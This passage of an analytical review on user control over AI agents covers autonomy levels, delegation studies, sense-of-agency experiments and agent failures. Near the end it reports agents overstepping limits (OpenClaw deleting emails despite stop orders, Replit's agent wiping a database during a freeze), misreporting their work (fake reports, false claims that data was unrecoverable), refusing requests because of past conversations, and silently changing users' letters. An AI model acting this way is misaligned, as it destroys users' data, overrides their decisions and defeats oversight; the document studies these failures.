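| Approver | The agent works alone unless it is blocked or needs consent | Supplies missing passwords and approves or rejects consequential actions |
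| Observer | The agent makes every decision | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

An agent can consult the user at several of these levels, but the levels give the user very different amounts of control. If the user is a consultant, the agent might ask what they want from the report. If the user is an approver, the agent chooses a format itself, such as casual bullet points, and asks them to confirm it.

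Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent can consult the user before every action, and a weak one can work alone on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that runs unsupervised with only a calculator is highly autonomous but can do little damage.

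They propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent operates. In their test, the agent first attempts tasks alone, and a tester adds more help in each round until the agent succeeds. This measures how much involvement the agent needs, not how much control it allows. An agent that finished every task alone would rank at the observer level, even if its user could pause it and edit its work.

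*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five roles to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. The labels can be confusing because an earlier scale, listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), makes the AI the consultant, which a person calls on for help.

### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and argues that good design can often achieve a high level of both. Scales like those above make it easy to assume that more automation always means less human control, an assumption he rejects and admits his own textbook had repeated.

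Shneiderman gives the example of a lift, where passengers choose a floor, see the button light up and watch the display as they travel. Automation moves the lift, coordinates it with others and keeps the doors shut between floors, but firefighters can override the normal controls. He also uses the example of a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically but shows the picture before the user takes it. Autofocus can still choose a bush instead of the person behind it, just as Shneiderman's own camera once focused on a poster, but the user can now see the problem and touch the right spot.

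Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation or patient control. A more automated device could choose doses from sensor readings, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger gives the patient control, but locks for typically six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger and also uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose, explains the limits to the patient, and lets hospital staff monitor the devices.

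He doesn't think every system should combine high automation with high control. An airbag has to act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. Automation and control can each be excessive, too. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation, because the manual did not describe the plane's automatic flight-control system and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so he favours safeguards such as oven doors that stay locked at high temperatures. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates this as two separate risks, over-automation and over-control.

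The examples show that automation and control can coexist, but this depends on what counts as control. A lift passenger controls the destination but almost nothing about how the lift gets there. This is close to Maes's view that people can specify a result and leave the method to someone else, though Shneiderman also insists on visible progress and feedback. A lift also has a short list of possible requests, whereas an agent told to "clear out my old emails" has to work out what result the person wants. Shneiderman places his examples on the two dimensions by judgement, without measuring either.

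Shneiderman also differs from Feng and colleagues on the machine's role. One of their five levels makes the user a collaborator, but Shneiderman says computers are not teammates or collaborators, and that designers should treat them as devices people operate. He still wants responsibility to stay with people, as he did in 1997.

### What people want to hand over

If automation and control are separate, people might want an agent to do most of a task while they keep the important decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. For nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

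Travel scored highest on average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51. Across all tasks, 16% of answers were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount", so most fell in between. In personal finance, 19% wanted no automation and 17% wanted complete automation, so no single default for an agent that handles money would suit both groups.

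People who trusted the AI more, or wanted it to take a leading role, also wanted it to do more of the task. But once the analysis accounted for other factors, how much collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict how much automation they wanted. This fits Shneiderman's claim that the two can vary separately. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. An agent that considers only whether it can produce the right result would miss that concern.

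Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but to ask before confirming one. This conclusion is stronger than the written answers support. In about 48% of usable answers, people asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they asked for help or collaboration, with 26% asking for both. Only 9% explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or some other final say. Some people may have taken that authority for granted, but we can't tell from the survey how many. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people may draw different boundaries after an agent makes a real mistake, such as booking them the wrong flight.

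In *ADCanvas*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed twelve blind and low-vision video creators using a working system to write audio description, the narration that explains what is happening on screen. The creators could edit the script themselves with a screen reader, or ask an AI agent about the video and have it draft or revise lines.

The agent sometimes treated a question as an instruction to edit, adding text to the script when participants asked what was happening in a scene. One participant reacted with "Whoa...I did not tell you to do that". Of 134 responses, 18 did not match what the participant had intended, and in most of these the agent had gone beyond the request. Such edits may be especially disruptive for people using a screen reader, who can't glance at the page to see what has changed.

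Some participants wanted the agent to watch a scene and suggest descriptions without being asked, as long as they could accept or reject them. Participants' ideas for controlling its initiative included locking the script, confirming each insertion, and putting the AI's text on a new line below their own. Li and colleagues recommend one mode in which the agent can only answer questions and another in which it proposes edits for review. All twelve participants rated the tool 6 or 7 out of 7 for usefulness despite its unwanted edits. The study was small and took place in a lab, but it shows that people can value an agent's help and still want to decide when it may change their work.

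### How well AI models judge when to ask

A language model acting as an agent often has to decide when to stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on this decision, using 156 short scenarios about tasks such as managing files, sending messages and buying things. Each scenario gave the model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

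An agent may need to ask the user a question because it lacks information or because it lacks permission. For example, it may know exactly which file the user means and still need permission to delete it. Horvitz's rule doesn't clearly distinguish these reasons, because it depends on how likely the user is to want an action and has no separate term for whether they have authorised it.

The scenarios included 48 matched pairs meant to differ in only one respect: whether the user had requested the action, how much was at stake, whether anyone could undo it, or whether other people would see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The proposed action is either to move a thumbnail image to the bin, where it can be restored for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

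Models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user hadn't, they acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Among three computer science students who judged the same scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65. These last two results are rough because 13 of the 24 scenario pairs used to measure them also differed in some other way.

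The models matched the students' majority answer in 51% to 73% of scenarios. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally also wrote a simple rule based on certain words and phrases. It matched the students' answer 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. An agent could therefore score well on agreement while ignoring whether a deletion is permanent. The students' answers are an uncertain standard, since the students agreed with one another only moderately.

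In a second test, Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, along with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. The second test also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, a model's answers about when it would ask are a poor guide to how often it will ask while doing a task.

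Asking the user did not always settle the matter either. When a model stopped with a question, Pochampally replied with a fixed message telling it to go ahead. The model took the action 97.5% of the time after simple permission questions, but only 33% of the time after questions about timing, because a go-ahead doesn't tell it whether to act now or later. The worked example assumes that one answer is enough, which holds well for simple permission questions but not for all questions.

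The three models tested did much better when a written policy determined the correct decision, scoring between 97% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. Their few mistakes were unnecessary questions. The models seem able to follow clear rules about when to act and when to ask, but less reliable at working this out for themselves. All the scenarios were invented, so the results don't show how often agents make these mistakes in real use.

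### Whether shifting control is itself unpredictable

An agent that sometimes acts and sometimes asks may be harder to predict than one that always does the same thing. Horvitz's rule can produce this problem even when it works correctly. In the archiving example, an agent that is 60% sure should go ahead. If the user is concentrating on something else and a wrong guess would carry a penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the agent needs to be 80% sure and should ask. The user sees the agent treat two similar newsletters differently, but doesn't see the calculation behind it. LookOut also kept learning from its users, so its behaviour could change over time.

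Research on automation gives some support to the objection. Shneiderman reports a common criticism that people spend more effort monitoring autonomous systems because they are unsure what those systems will do. Parasuraman and colleagues note that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. According to *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, performance, workload and awareness of the situation can depend on whether the person or the computer has the authority to change who does what. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in an automation standard that people can't stay aware of a system's state passively. A user who has done nothing for ten minutes may therefore be badly prepared to make a decision that the agent suddenly hands back.

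Language models add another source of unpredictability. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, how often a model chose to act varied by between 4 and 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models also gave different answers when they saw an identical scenario five times. This unpredictability may also weaken users' sense of control. Haggard and colleagues found much weaker intentional binding when the delay between a key press and a tone was unpredictable, although that task is very different from an agent deciding whether to ask about an email.

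The objection is weaker when users can see or set the conditions under which control shifts. In LookOut's manual mode, users could have a red check mark appear whenever the program would have acted on its own, then hover over the program's icon to see what it would have done. This let them learn how it behaved before letting it act. The modes that Li and colleagues propose would make the boundary even clearer, because an agent in question-only mode would never edit the script. Pochampally's results suggest that models can follow such explicit rules, but none of these studies tested whether users could predict an agent's next action more accurately as a result.

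Fixed rules also lose some of the efficiency Horvitz wanted. An agent that must ask before every permanent deletion is easy to predict, but it will also ask about messages it estimates the user is 99.9% likely to want deleted.

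## Whether giving orders in words weakens the feeling of control

However a person and an agent divide the work, the person contributes mostly words, such as a request, an answer to a question or an order to stop. Shneiderman, like Hutchins and colleagues, suspected that language distances users from what they are working on. Since 2015, psychologists have tested whether using language also weakens the feeling of control. Most have measured intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect.

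A spoken order differs from a key press in two ways. The person uses their voice instead of a hand, and they leave the action to someone or something else. Most experiments have tested only one of these differences, so a result about speaking may not apply to giving orders.

### Saying "go" instead of pressing a key

In *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces*, Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015) asked 14 people to press Enter or say "go" at a moment of their choosing. A tone followed half a second later. Each person completed 320 trials while watching a Libet clock, and reported when they had acted or when the tone had sounded. The software had to recognize only one word and made no more than four errors in any block of 40 trials, so recognition errors probably had little effect.

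They then ran a second experiment with different timing and 13 usable participants. In the results of both, a positive number means that the action and the tone seemed closer together than they were:

| Experiment and action | Shift of the action | Shift of the tone | Total binding | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, key press | 23 ms | 23 ms | 46 ms | 36 ms |
| 1, voice | 40 ms | 6 ms | 46 ms | 94 ms |
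| 2, key press | 47 ms | 48 ms | 94 ms | 176 ms |
| 2, voice | −6 ms | −4 ms | −10 ms | 95 ms |

In the first experiment, average binding was the same for both actions. It was statistically reliable only for the key press, because people's scores varied much more when they used their voice. Limerick and colleagues concluded that speaking reduces the sense of agency. But they never compared the two actions directly, and a difference in statistical reliability doesn't show that the actions differ.

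In the first experiment, the researchers counted the end of the word as the moment of action. Participants placed their own speech 316 ms earlier than that, and "go" takes about 300 ms to say, so they apparently felt that they had acted when they began to speak. For them, the tone came about 800 ms after the action, a delay at which binding is less likely. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which they counted from the start of the word and shortened the delay to 300 ms.

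This time the voice and key-press averages differed by 104 ms, but binding wasn't statistically reliable even for the key press. If people's voice and key-press scores were unrelated, a gap that size in such a small and varied group would also miss the usual threshold for significance. The new timing may have caused another problem, since the tone now sounded roughly when people finished saying "go".

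Limerick and colleagues offer two explanations for a weaker sense of agency with speech. The first draws on Shneiderman's argument that speaking uses the working memory people need for thinking. There is also evidence that a heavier memory load reduces the sense of agency. This seems a poor explanation for the result of an experiment in which people only had to say "go". The second is that speech gives the brain fewer cues. People hear and feel themselves speak, but when they press a key they can also see and touch it. If this is right, a voice assistant that vibrated when it accepted a command might make users feel more in control.

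In *How latency, action modality and display modality influence the sense of agency*, Winkler, Stiens and colleagues (2020) used a task closer to everyday life. In a virtual room, 31 people switched on a lamp, a tablet and a computer by voice or with a button. Each object responded after 150, 450 or 750 ms. They saw the room through a headset or on an ordinary monitor.

Voice commands weakened the sense of agency on the indirect measure. They also lowered reported agency with the headset but not with the monitor. Longer delays lowered reported agency but didn't affect the indirect measure, although binding had almost disappeared by 650 ms in Haggard and colleagues' experiment. A slow response may therefore make people report less control even if the indirect measure doesn't change.

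### Evidence that speech does produce binding

*Words of Agency*, by Pascolini, Stephenson and colleagues, reports three experiments at the University of East Anglia. Each had 32 participants, of whom 29 to 31 remained in the analysis. Participants said "go" into a microphone and heard a tone between 500 and 1,500 ms later. They then held down a key for as long as they thought the interval had lasted. The researchers divided this time by the real interval, so a score of 0.90 means that a one-second interval seemed to last 900 ms. In the control condition, the computer produced both events.

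| Experiment | Control | Own key press | Own "go" | Experimenter's action | Computer's "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 (participant watches a key press) | Not tested |
| 2 | 0.95 | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.92 (participant only hears "go") | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.91 | Not tested | 0.81 | 0.86 (participant watches "go" being said) | 0.92 |

In all three experiments, people reliably perceived the interval as shorter after saying "go" themselves than in the control condition. This is much stronger evidence than the absence of reliable binding in two groups of 14 and 13. But it doesn't show that speaking produces as much binding as pressing a key. Only the first experiment compared the two, and although the difference wasn't significant, the effect was larger for the key press (0.80 standard deviations) than for the voice (0.44). The method may also have understated binding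 for speech. The researchers measured the interval from the end of the action. If people felt that they had acted at the start of the word, as in Limerick and colleagues' experiment, they were reproducing a longer interval than the one measured.

Participants also rated their control over the tone from 1 to 8, and these ratings didn't differ between speaking and pressing a key. Speech therefore probably produces binding, though perhaps less than a key press does, and its effect on reported control is small or depends on the setting.

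In these experiments, however, "go" worked as a voice-operated switch with only one possible effect, so it was hardly an instruction.

### Giving orders to people

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, studied orders given without speech. They tested 28 people in pairs, each with a leader and a follower. The leader pressed a key, which produced a tone after 100 to 600 ms. When the follower heard the tone, they had to press a second key as quickly as possible. Either person might then have to estimate the time between the leader's key press and the tone, or between the tone and the follower's key press. Each pair swapped roles halfway through.

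Leaders judged both intervals to be shorter than followers did. Pfister and colleagues conclude that leaders felt agency over the follower's action as well as the tone. But in the uncorrected estimates, people strongly underestimated the intervals in every condition except when followers judged their own reaction time. The difference in the second interval may therefore come from something unusual about timing one's own hurried response, not from the leader's feeling of control.

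In a second experiment, the follower's key press produced another tone. Didion and colleagues reported that neither leaders nor followers showed binding for this second tone. This is surprising for the followers, whose own key press caused it, but the method may explain it, because comparing leaders with followers would miss any shortening that both experienced.

In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander ordered the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Agents showed less binding when following orders than when choosing freely. Commanders also showed less binding when giving orders than when acting for themselves, so the agents' lost sense of agency apparently didn't pass to the commanders.

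*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* reports a study in which people either gave orders or passed them on. The two roles differed in how responsible people felt but not in their interval estimates. The study had no condition in which people acted directly, so the sense of agency could have been strong in both roles or weak in both.

These results suggest that giving an order can weaken the feeling of agency even when it is obeyed. People may react differently when they give an order to a computer. Didion and colleagues cite earlier research in which two people who pressed a key together both showed binding for the result, while people who shared the task with a computer did not.

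### Giving orders to a computer

Didion and colleagues adapted the leader and follower experiment by replacing the follower with a computer. In their first study, which analysed data from 35 people, a key press caused a beep, the computer then spoke a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the time between the key press and the beep, made no reliable error in judging the time between the beep and the voice, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. Binding thus weakened as events got further from the person's own action.

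The researchers worried that the beep was an unnatural extra step and that participants did not care where a square went. Their second study was the points game described in the first section, which had no beep. Among the 47 people analysed, they found binding between the key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement.

The first interval began with the participant's own key press, while the second ran between two events produced by the computer, so the difference might come from making a movement and not from a loss of agency. The scoring also makes it hard to say where binding ended. Errors depend on an interval's length, so the researchers used a regression to remove that effect and analysed what remained. If they fitted one regression to all the estimates, as their description suggests, the remaining errors would average about zero across both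 intervals, and a negative score for one would almost guarantee a positive score for the other. The results show that people perceived the intervals differently, but a score near zero doesn't establish that they had no feeling of agency over the movement.

The participants' judgements are easier to interpret. People mostly credited themselves with the movement when they had chosen its direction, but not when they had pressed the space bar to let the computer choose. Winning or losing points made little difference to these judgements. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for their instructions should encourage them to reflect, for example through deliberate friction.

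The paper attributes the result to how specific the command was, but the two conditions also differed in actual control. The arrow keys let people decide where the character went, while the space bar let them decide only when it moved. People's judgements of control were roughly correct in both conditions.

### A partner that might step in

An assistant may also act without waiting for an order. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, tested whether this possibility alone changes how people experience their own actions. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red before they stopped it. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others they worked with "Bobby", a program that had a smiling avatar and stopped the circle on 30% of trials.

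The analysis included only trials in which the participant had stopped the circle, yet people reported less control when Bobby could have stopped it instead. Their average rating out of 100 fell from 69 alone to 63 with Bobby in the first experiment (123 people analysed), and from 72 to 62 in the second (102 people). But binding increased with Bobby, meaning that the interval between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour seemed shorter. Pooled across both experiments, the evidence was very strong for lower ratings but modest for increased binding.

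The second experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but couldn't act. In that condition, neither measure differed reliably from when people worked alone, so the partner's ability to step in seems to matter more than its presence. Le and colleagues suggest that binding increased because people could have left the job to Bobby but chose to do it themselves, or because the brain works harder to separate its own actions from a partner's. Bobby took no instructions, so the study is better evidence about sharing a task than about giving orders.

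### Whether binding measures agency at all

If reported control falls while binding rises, the two measures may reflect different levels of the sense of agency. Binding may also reflect something other than agency. Pascolini and colleagues' participants showed as much binding when they watched the experimenter press a key as when they pressed it themselves, yet they reported little control over the tone that followed the experimenter's key press.

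Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Intentional Binding* that many binding results could be by-products of the procedure. Studies that use interval estimates often compare a condition in which people act with one in which they only watch or listen. These conditions differ in whether the person moves as well as in agency, and movement can itself distort the perception of time.

The University of Würzburg researchers first reproduced the usual result with 40 people. Participants either pressed a key that turned a white icon yellow, or watched an icon appear and turn yellow by itself. They underestimated the interval before the colour change by 149 ms when they acted and by 79 ms when they watched. On average, they rated their responsibility for the change at 74% when they acted and 11% when they watched.

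A second experiment, with another 40 people, included a key press in both conditions. In one, the key again turned a white icon yellow. In the other, people pressed a key for icons that had already been changing colour at random, so the next change seemed likely to happen anyway. Responsibility ratings still differed, at 79% and 26%, but the difference in binding vanished, with people underestimating the intervals by 131 and 143 ms. The data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of the size earlier studies had found.

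Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people perceive events as closer together in time when they belong to the same episode, whether or not they feel in control of them. Other findings also weaken the link between this binding effect and agency. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding didn't depend on whether people could predict which effect their action would have. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that binding comes from comparing a predicted effect with the real one.

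One reply is that the key press in the second Würzburg experiment did trigger the last colour change, even when participants thought it hadn't. Some of them might have registered the connection without being aware of it. Gutzeit and colleagues take the low ratings as evidence that participants had little sense of agency, but ratings measure a considered judgement, and binding is supposed to detect a feeling that can differ from that judgement.

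The experiment also tested interval reproduction, and Gutzeit and colleagues say their findings don't transfer directly to the Libet clock. They cite a clock study in which people showed more binding when they believed they, rather than another person, had produced a tone. However, they note that clock studies may have similar problems, because baseline trials contain fewer events than trials with both an action and a tone.

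Le and colleagues accept that the measure is disputed but argue that it is still useful when conditions are closely matched. Their participants pressed the same key whether or not Bobby could act, so movement alone can't explain the difference. Pascolini and colleagues reply to a related criticism, that binding reflects any cause and effect. In their experiments, a computer's "go" caused the tone just as a person's did, but it produced no binding.

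The criticism is most serious for the study by Didion and colleagues, which compared an interval that began with a key press to one that didn't, and for the study by Pascolini and colleagues, which compared speaking to hearing two tones. It matters less for comparisons between a voice command and a key press, since people act in both. But a word lasts longer than a key press and has a less definite starting point, which could affect timing without affecting agency.

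### What remains without binding

If we set aside intentional binding as a measure of the feeling of control, Limerick and colleagues' experiments provide no evidence about the effect of speech, because they didn't ask people how much control they felt they had. The ratings from the other studies give little reason to think that speaking in itself makes people feel less in control. Pascolini and colleagues found no difference between voice and key press, and Winkler and colleagues found one only with a headset.

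Other features of the interaction had clearer effects on people's reports. People reported less agency when the system responded slowly, and less control when a partner could have acted instead. They also mostly denied causing an outcome that the computer had chosen at random. These conditions can all occur whether the user speaks, types or presses a button. Ratings have their own weaknesses, but with them people are at least asked about control directly.

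### From tones to real assistants

These experiments leave out much of what happens when someone uses an assistant. The effects arrived within about a second and a half, while an agent may work for minutes or hours. Winkler and colleagues' lamp experiment is the closest to everyday use, because people switch on lamps by voice and expect an immediate response.

The commands also needed no interpretation, since "go" had one meaning and an arrow key specified the whole outcome. A real request has to be put into words, and this may take enough thought to make the working-memory explanation matter more than it did in the laboratory. The assistant can also misunderstand the request. Limerick and colleagues deliberately kept recognition errors rare, so their results can't show how repeated errors affect the feeling of control.

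Didion and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to personal agents or to decisions with serious consequences. Many commands also fall between the two kinds they tested. Someone who tells an agent to "clear out my old emails" hasn't specified each deletion, as a player did by pressing an arrow key, but the agent doesn't choose messages at random either. It tries to work out what the user wants. The experiment doesn't show whether people would feel that they had caused those deletions, or whether that feeling would depend on the agent guessing correctly.

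## Commands that are misheard, ignored or exceeded

The commands in those experiments could hardly go wrong. In ordinary use, a system can fail to do what someone told it in four ways. Suppose a user tells an email agent to archive everything from Anna but not to delete anything:

| Failure | Example | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition: the system gets the words wrong | It hears "Hannah" and archives her messages | The choice of instruction, since the agent acts on one the user never gave |
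| Misreading: it has the right words but the wrong meaning | It archives every message that mentions Anna | Control over whatever the user left unstated |
| Non-compliance: it has the right meaning but doesn't follow it | It deletes some of the messages | The ability to limit or stop the agent |
| Overreach: it does more than the user asked | It archives the messages, then blocks Anna's address | Control over actions the user never thought to rule out |

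Typing prevents misrecognition but none of the other three.

### Why users often can't tell what went wrong

A user who finds messages missing from their inbox can't tell the cause from their absence alone. If a voice assistant displays a transcript, the user can at least rule out misrecognition. It is harder to tell whether the assistant misread an instruction or disregarded it, because the user sees what it did but not how it interpreted the request.

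Users can't rely on asking an agent what it did, because its account may be false. Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about agents from Reddit and found that about 10% of the failures involved an agent misreporting its own actions. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged.

Whether repeating a command helps depends on why it failed. Background noise may have gone by the second attempt, but a recogniser that handles someone's accent badly will probably make the same mistake again. Rephrasing can correct a misreading. It is less likely to help if the agent interpreted the request correctly but did something else, and it can't help if the agent isn't checking for new messages. Neither repeating nor rephrasing a command can restore a file that the agent has permanently deleted.

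### Misheard and misread commands

Speech recognisers tend to make more mistakes with voices that differ from most of the recordings they were trained on. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large technology companies and found about 35 errors per 100 words for Black American speakers and 19 for white speakers. Recognition has improved since then, so these numbers don't show how large the gap is today. The same problem could affect anyone whose speech is rare in the training recordings, including people with regional accents or speech impairments.

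When a system misunderstands people, they often have to fix the problem themselves. In a 2021 diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, African American users changed how they spoke so that voice technology would understand them, and the errors left them feeling that the technology wasn't made for them. Someone who has to change their accent to set a timer loses some control over how they speak, even though the command succeeds.

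A system can also hear a command that nobody gave. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Portland, Oregon, in which Amazon's assistant Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple couldn't correct the mistake because they didn't know about it until the employee told them. In another case, an Alexa device in Germany started playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music stopped only when police entered the flat and unplugged the device.

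Misreadings happen with typed requests too. A student at MIT asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make her headshot look more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She hadn't defined "professional", and the tool made changes she hadn't asked for.

Some cases could be either a misreading or overreach. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen, which cost him about $31 including fees and delivery. Operator may have taken "find" to mean "get me", or it may have found the eggs as instructed and then exceeded the request by buying them.

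### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems act as people intend, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but it started deleting messages from her real one.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reposted Yue's account and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. A note in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting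 it, "like I was defusing a bomb". Wang and colleagues report that she ended the process there, after the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, a process that shortens a long conversation. A language model doesn't carry a memory of the conversation from one step to the next. At each step, the agent's software sends it a text containing the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier actions, and the model produces the next action from that. The text has a maximum length, known as the context window. A rule can drop out as follows:

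1. The user states a task and a rule, and the software adds both to the text.
2. The agent searches the inbox, and the software adds the contents of the messages it finds.
3. When the text approaches its maximum length, the software replaces the older parts with a summary.
4. The summary keeps the task but leaves out the rule.
5. The model continues the task from a text that no longer contains the rule.

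If the context window holds 200,000 tokens, an average email takes up 500 and the rule takes up 20, about 400 emails would fill the window and the rule would make up one ten-thousandth of it. Tom's Hardware compares compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which also discards some detail, except that with compaction it is harder to predict which details will be lost.

This would explain why the small inbox gave Yue false confidence. If the inbox never filled the context window, the rule was still there each time she tested the agent. Her tests were good evidence that the agent would wait for her approval, but only in short conversations.

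Compaction doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored her attempts to stop it, because those messages were new and should have been the last to be summarized. The software may have held them until the model finished its current series of actions, which would have been too late, but Yue's account doesn't confirm this. She wasn't sure of the full cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

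Afterwards the agent wrote that she had a "right to be upset" and that it would turn her request into a permanent rule. The rule helps only if the software saves it where compaction can't remove it.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app by describing what he wanted to a coding agent made by Replit. According to TechTarget, he complained on 17 July that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a test.

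The agent then deleted the app's database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SFist (2025), citing Lemkin's screenshots, reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database looked empty. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model produces it after the event and has no reliable record of why it acted. The agent acknowledged the freeze in its replies, so the freeze was in its input by then, but this doesn't show that it was there when the agent ran the command.

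The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that he would challenge the agent's account if the same thing happened again.

Lemkin first overestimated his control and then underestimated it. During the freeze, he seemed to be protected, but the agent could still change the live database. After the deletion, he believed for a while that he couldn't undo it, when in fact he could.

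Reports differ on how serious the loss was. Fortune describes a live company database, while heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit began separating development databases from live ones.

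Separating the databases limits what the agent can reach, much as Kasbah enforced its $9 minimum. The freeze, however, depended on the agent obeying it. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the model weighs against other requests.

### When earlier directions outweigh the latest one

An assistant can also give old instructions too much weight. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected public reports of assistants that resisted new requests because of past conversations. One user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, pointed out that the user had announced several "final" attempts that day, and called the requests procrastination.

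Yang then tested six models. Each spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive, played by a program, then asked for a message that contradicted the position reached in the conversation, such as a letter offering Alex the job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. Some models resisted because of the earlier conversation, since five of the models wrote all 130 messages when they received the same requests without it.

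Such resistance isn't always a failure. The executive gave no reason for the change of mind, and Claude usually asked for an explanation or suggested reconsidering before it would write the letter. Horvitz's rule would sometimes favour asking a question when someone could lose their job because of a mistake. But the user had made a clear request and hadn't asked for advice.

Hidden changes are harder to defend. Of the 197 messages the models did supply, 71 contained unrequested changes, such as an added apology. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained an email announcing that decision. Another 45 contained no email, and 36 contained one that announced something else, such as a pause before going public.

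Yang tested how people respond to such a change by giving 360 participants a scripted assistant and a fictional $10,000 investment. They first worked with the assistant on a letter supporting the investment, then decided to withdraw and asked it for a cancellation letter. In one group of 60, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment and did not point out the difference. Participants could read the full text on the screen and ask for changes.

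In that group, 45 people (75.0%) sent the suspension letter and seven sent a cancellation. When the assistant wrote what people had asked for, 53 of 60 sent a cancellation. Yet on a seven-point scale, people rated the two assistants almost equally on how much each had questioned the decision (2.57 for the one that changed the letter and 2.52 for the one that didn't), so the assistant's change to their decision seemed to them much like ordinary help.

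Some of the 45 participants who sent the suspension letter may have noticed the change and accepted it. Afterwards, 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, while 11 still said they wanted to cancel. Many people were also undecided, since 43% of those with the obedient assistant ended up preferring suspension. Yang didn't ask participants how much control they felt they had, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of this.

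### What users and journalists report

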